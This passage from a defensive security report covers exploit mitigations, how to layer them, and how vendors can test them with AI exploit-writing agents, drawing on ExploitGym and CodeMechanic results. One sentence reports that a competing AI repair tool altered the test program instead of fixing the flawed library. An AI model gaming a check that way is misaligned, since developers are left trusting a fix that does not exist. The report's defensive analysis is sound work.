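| 1. Check that existing mitigations cover the code | Scan everything it ships, including drivers | Set options explicitly and check bought-in libraries | Check products before buying them |
| 2. Remove whole classes of flaw | Use memory-safe languages for new components | Do the same for new modules | Switch off features nobody uses |
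| 3. Combine defences that fail for different reasons | Test defences together | Add a sandbox before a second kind of randomization | Separate machines on the network |
| 4. Limit and record crashes | Slow down restarts and collect reports | Give each restarted process a new memory layout | Investigate repeated crashes |
| 5. Plan for replacement | Start the successor before release | Keep the program easy to rebuild | Set an end date for devices without updates |

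Coverage comes first because it is usually cheap to fix, and because an agent doesn't need a bypass where a defence is missing.

### Checking coverage

A compiler setting left FreeBSD's function unprotected, but software teams can end up with similar gaps without choosing any setting. The standard version of GCC, a widely used C and C++ compiler, leaves hardening options off, and Linux distributions change its defaults in different ways. OpenSSF's *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* (2025) therefore recommends writing the options into a project's build scripts.

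Most of these options protect only the code that a team compiles with them. A prebuilt library has only the protections its maker gave it, and in 2010 one such library was enough to defeat ASLR in Adobe Reader. Teams may also be unable to harden a program after distributing it, so OpenSSF advises deciding deliberately on each mitigation before release.

Operators can't recompile the software they buy, but they can check which mitigations it uses. Yu, Del Nin and colleagues did this for thousands of devices in *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996* (2022), using files that manufacturers offer for download. They didn't need source code or the manufacturers' help. A large buyer could run the same checks and make passing them a condition of purchase.

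### Two layers with one weakness

Once existing defences cover the code, defenders should next buy one that fails for a different reason. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents can build 100 working exploits against a program with no mitigations, and a software team can choose among three defences. Randomized addresses and shuffled functions each slow the team's servers enough to cost $20,000 a year, and a sandbox costs $30,000.

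An attacker who can leak addresses gets past both kinds of randomization, and 27 of the 100 exploits include such a leak. Each kind also lets through three exploits for reasons specific to that kind. The sandbox lets through 40 exploits, whether or not they include a leak.

| Defences | Yearly cost | Exploits that still work |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 100 |
| Randomized addresses | $20,000 | 30 |
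| Shuffled functions | $20,000 | 30 |
| Sandbox | $30,000 | 40 |
| Randomized addresses and shuffled functions | $40,000 | 27 |
| Randomized addresses and sandbox | $50,000 | 12 |
| All three | $70,000 | 11 |

Randomized addresses and shuffled functions look equally good on their own, but 27 percent of exploits get past both because the same 27 leaks defeat both layers. Multiplying the fractions that survive each defence would predict only 9 percent. Adding shuffled functions to randomized addresses stops three more exploits, at about $6,700 each. The sandbox is the weakest defence on its own, but adding it to randomized addresses stops 18 more, at about $1,700 each.

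The 12 in the table was calculated as if sandbox failures were independent of leaks. A powerful flaw may provide both a leak and a sandbox escape, so the real figure would probably be higher. Defenders can find it only by testing the defences together.

Operators can also switch off features they don't need, much as Google did when it restricted io_uring. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) recommends limiting what can reach important systems and dividing networks so that one compromised device does not expose the rest. These controls don't depend on memory layout, so an address leak won't defeat them.

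### Turning crashes into evidence

A mitigation can stop an exploit by ending the program, but the attacker may try again. Software teams can give each restarted process a new memory layout and lengthen the restart delay after repeated crashes, as Apple did for iMessage. On a server, however, an attacker could trigger those delays on purpose to disrupt the service.

Operators should keep crash records somewhere an intruder on the crashed machine cannot erase them. Routers and similar devices may keep few records, but their network traffic can reveal an attack. deSouza suggests blocking outbound connections that these devices don't need, and investigating any attempt to make one.

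### Testing a mitigation before release

Vendors often justify a new mitigation by saying that it makes attacks harder. halvarflake (2020), a former member of Google's Project Zero, objected that outsiders can't check this. Vendors would do better to name past flaws that nobody should be able to exploit reliably once the mitigation is on, or to state a minimum number of months that an exploit should take to develop. Google did something like this in 2022 when it predicted how many of the previous year's exploits its trial defences would hinder.

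halvarflake would then give an experienced exploit developer four to eight weeks to attack the mitigation using those past flaws. Most mitigations fail to live up to their promise, in halvarflake's experience, and the vendor should welcome that result because it avoids imposing a useless cost on everybody.

With AI agents, vendors can add a larger, repeatable test. The vendor gives the agents a set of real flaws and a fixed budget, and has them try to exploit each flaw many times with the mitigation on and equally often with it off. All the product's other defences should stay on throughout. In the invented example, shuffled functions have a survival fraction of 30 percent when tested alone. The decision should rest on the test with address randomization already on, where 27 of the 30 remaining exploits still work, or 90 percent.

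The vendor should set a maximum survival fraction before seeing any results, and revise the design if agents exceed it. Suppose the limit is 30 percent. If agents can exploit 50 flaws without the mitigation and ten of them with it, the survival fraction is 20 percent, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 34 percent. With 40 out of 200, the range narrows to about 15 to 26 percent, which is entirely under the limit. Repeating runs on the same flaws does not narrow the range in this way, because those runs are not independent evidence about other flaws.

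Such a test could make ten attempts on each of 50 flaws with the mitigation on and ten more with it off, or 1,000 attempts in all. That would cost about $35,000 at GPT-5.5's cost per task in ExploitGym. Eight weeks of an exploit developer's time would cost about $32,000 at the salary figures in the 2017 RAND study. Both together would cost a vendor much less than a failed mitigation on millions of machines.

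The ExploitGym experiment also shows how a test can mislead. Wang and colleagues recorded 36 tasks that GPT-5.4 refused for safety reasons and 23 that GLM-5.1 refused, and a vendor that counted refusals as failed attacks would overrate its mitigation. A vendor should also test with more than one model, because different models succeed on different flaws. In the main test, Mythos Preview exploited 56 flaws that no other model did, and GPT-5.5 exploited 26 that no other model did.

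Somebody must also check whether each successful run got past the mitigation. For most models, Wang and colleagues had two AI judges from different companies review each successful run, and people reviewed the cases where the judges disagreed. The judges agreed on 294 of 313 runs. The vendor's experts should also review a sample of the cases where the judges agree, and read the failed runs, since a run that nearly succeeded may need only a stronger model to succeed. The report should include the number of crashes before each success. An exploit that needs 50 crashes is much less useful to an attacker than one that works the first time, although both count as successes when the agent can reset the target.

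Testing can continue after release. Google's kernelCTF contest runs experimental defences on an old, seldom updated kernel, so researchers can use public flaws and spend their time on the defences. The contest pays only for clear bypasses, so an exploit that uses a buffer overflow earns nothing if the mitigation covers only use-after-free flaws. That rule measures the mitigation more cleanly, but vendors should still record the exploits that go around it, because attackers will use them.

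Hardware mitigations need testing before the chip's design is final. Apple's attack team tested Memory Integrity Enforcement first with theoretical attacks, then on simulated hardware and then on prototype chips. That work let Apple remove whole attack strategies before release, but Calif's exploit shows that defenders need a plan to replace even a well-tested mitigation.

### Late arrival in hardware and firmware

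A new mitigation can take years to reach the machines that need it. Memory tagging reached the iPhone six years after Arm published its specification, and older iPhones will never have it because they lack the hardware.

Small devices such as routers and cameras can lag even further behind. Yu and colleagues collected 18,020 firmware images (the software built into such devices) from 38 vendors and managed to unpack 10,685 of them, which contained about three million program files. They compared these files with programs from Debian, a version of Linux for ordinary computers.

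| Defence | Device programs | Debian programs |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | 29.7 percent | 85.3 percent |
| Non-executable stack | 76.2 percent | 99.7 percent |
| Built so that ASLR can move the program | 11.6 percent | 94.0 percent |

Even the 29.7 percent for canaries overstates how widely vendors use them, because two makers of storage devices account for most of it. Without those two, the share is about 3 percent. None of the 2,062 kernels that Yu and colleagues could check for KASLR used it, and all but 14 were too old to support it.

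The delay came mostly from old software. The average kernel was 65 months old when the vendor built it into a product. One popular tool for assembling device software did not fully support canaries until 2013, eight years after they became available in GCC. Vendors were using versions of the tool that were five years old on average. They also copied compiled files from one product to the next, so each file appeared in about 11 firmware images. This copying spreads missing defences, but rebuilding one file could improve many products.

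Updates rarely added mitigations. Yu and colleagues followed about 279,000 programs through successive versions of the same product, and more than 99.9 percent neither gained nor lost a given mitigation. The exception was the non-executable stack, which almost no device programs had before 2010 and nearly all had in recent years, partly because newer Linux kernels removed an obstacle on one type of processor. The images run only to 2021 and most came from a few vendors, so today's figures may be better.

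A mitigation added to Linux now would reach the average device in this sample about five and a half years later, if vendors kept the same habits. Under the middle scenario for AI's effect, attackers would routinely bypass it after 2.3 years, so such devices would receive it only after it had lost much of its value.

### Stopping one flaw at a time

Defenders can respond much faster to a flaw they already know about. The best response is a patch, but testing one takes time, and a temporary change can sometimes block the attack in the meantime. Aspect's *CVE-2026-31431*, a notice for customers of its automated build systems, describes a case from May 2026. A Linux flaw let an ordinary user change data in the kernel's memory, and operators could either install a fixed version or stop the kernel from loading the module that contained the flaw. Either change took effect only once they had replaced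 the machines already running. deSouza recommends getting such emergency measures approved in advance, so that nobody has to argue about them during an attack.

AI can also write a temporary defence for a single flaw. *CodeMechanic* (Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that starts from an input that crashes a program. A language model works out which piece of memory the program was using and where it begins and ends. The system then adds a check just before the dangerous access that stops the program if the access would fall outside those limits. If a photo program writes a caption past the end of a 100-byte space, for instance, the check ends the program before it writes the 101st byte, so an attacker who might have taken over the program can now only crash it.

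This is deliberately less ambitious than asking a model to repair the program. A model that can change anything may stop the crash without fixing the flaw. In one case, a competing system changed the test program that exposed the flaw and left the vulnerable library untouched.

Zheng and colleagues tested CodeMechanic on 101 real flaws, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from June 2025. CodeMechanic stopped the original crash for an average of 37.2 flaws with one attempt at each, and for 51 with five attempts. The five-attempt run cost $9.90 in total. Two competing systems stopped 36 and 45 crashes with five attempts.

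A change could stop the crash and still be wrong. The team checked the 51 changes by hand and found that 34 were acceptable and 17 broke something the program was supposed to do. Half of the acceptable changes had the same effect as the developers' own repair, while the others blocked the reported access but left related problems unfixed. CodeMechanic cost about 29 cents per acceptable change, excluding reviewers' time. Its competitors produced 23 and 17 acceptable changes.

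That review is hard to skip when a third of the changes are wrong. Some of the faulty checks used limits that were too narrow, so they would block the flaw but also shut the program down during normal use. Others contained a memory address copied from the test run and might not stop an attack if the program loaded at a different address. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but the experiment didn't test any.

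CodeMechanic handled only memory accesses outside an object's limits, and it stopped only two of eight crashes on the stack. It does not cover use-after-free flaws, because a program usually has no reliable way to tell whether memory is still in use. It also needs a crashing input and the ability to rebuild the program, so it suits vendors and software teams better than operators. Like any patch, a published check can show attackers where the flaw was, which is a reason to follow it quickly with a full repair.

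Mathias Payer, who expects agents to make tedious mitigations useless, also helped design CodeMechanic. The two are consistent because this kind of check blocks exploitation of one known flaw until the developers fix it properly, rather than trying to make every exploit in the program harder.

### When to keep a worn mitigation

The best reason to keep a mitigation after its first bypass is that most attackers may still have trouble with it, as they did with DEP. Other defences may also depend on it, as CFI depends on non-executable memory.

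Overhead is the main reason to remove a defence. Just after getting past Apple's newest defence, Calif wrote that "If performance didn't matter, many security problems would be easy to solve". Yu and colleagues measured the overhead of standard defences on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer. The non-executable stack had no measurable overhead, while canaries slowed benchmark programs by 6.6 percent. Five standard defences together slowed the programs by 10.9 percent and made them 17.3 percent larger. A defence with no overhead is worth keeping even if it is almost ineffective, but canaries on a slow device need to stop some attacks to justify the slowdown.

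A mitigation can also make a product less secure. Horn (2020), a researcher at Project Zero, examined protections that Samsung had added to the Linux kernel on one of its phones. Horn thought they stopped only simple attack tools that nobody had adapted to Samsung phones. They also gave attackers more code to exploit and made it harder for Samsung to adopt newer kernels.

A vendor can use the same on-and-off test it runs before release to help decide whether to retire an old mitigation. Each year, or whenever much stronger models appear, the vendor switches off only that mitigation. If agents succeed about as often and with about as few crashes with it on or off, the mitigation is adding very little. The vendor should then remove it if it slows the product or complicates updates, and otherwise keep it. If success rates jump when it is off, the mitigation still matters, perhaps because another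 defence relies on it.

Agent test results alone do not justify removing a mitigation, because the agents may know only the methods that current models use most. Human experts should look for attacks that the old mitigation still blocks, and the vendor should keep it until a replacement has reached most users. Devices that are rarely updated may need the old mitigation for years longer.

Operators can rarely make this choice for software they did not write, but they can retire the device. If a medical or industrial machine has to stay in service without patches, deSouza recommends extra controls around it and a written exception that somebody reviews regularly. The review should check for new flaws and whether the machine's mitigations still cover its software.
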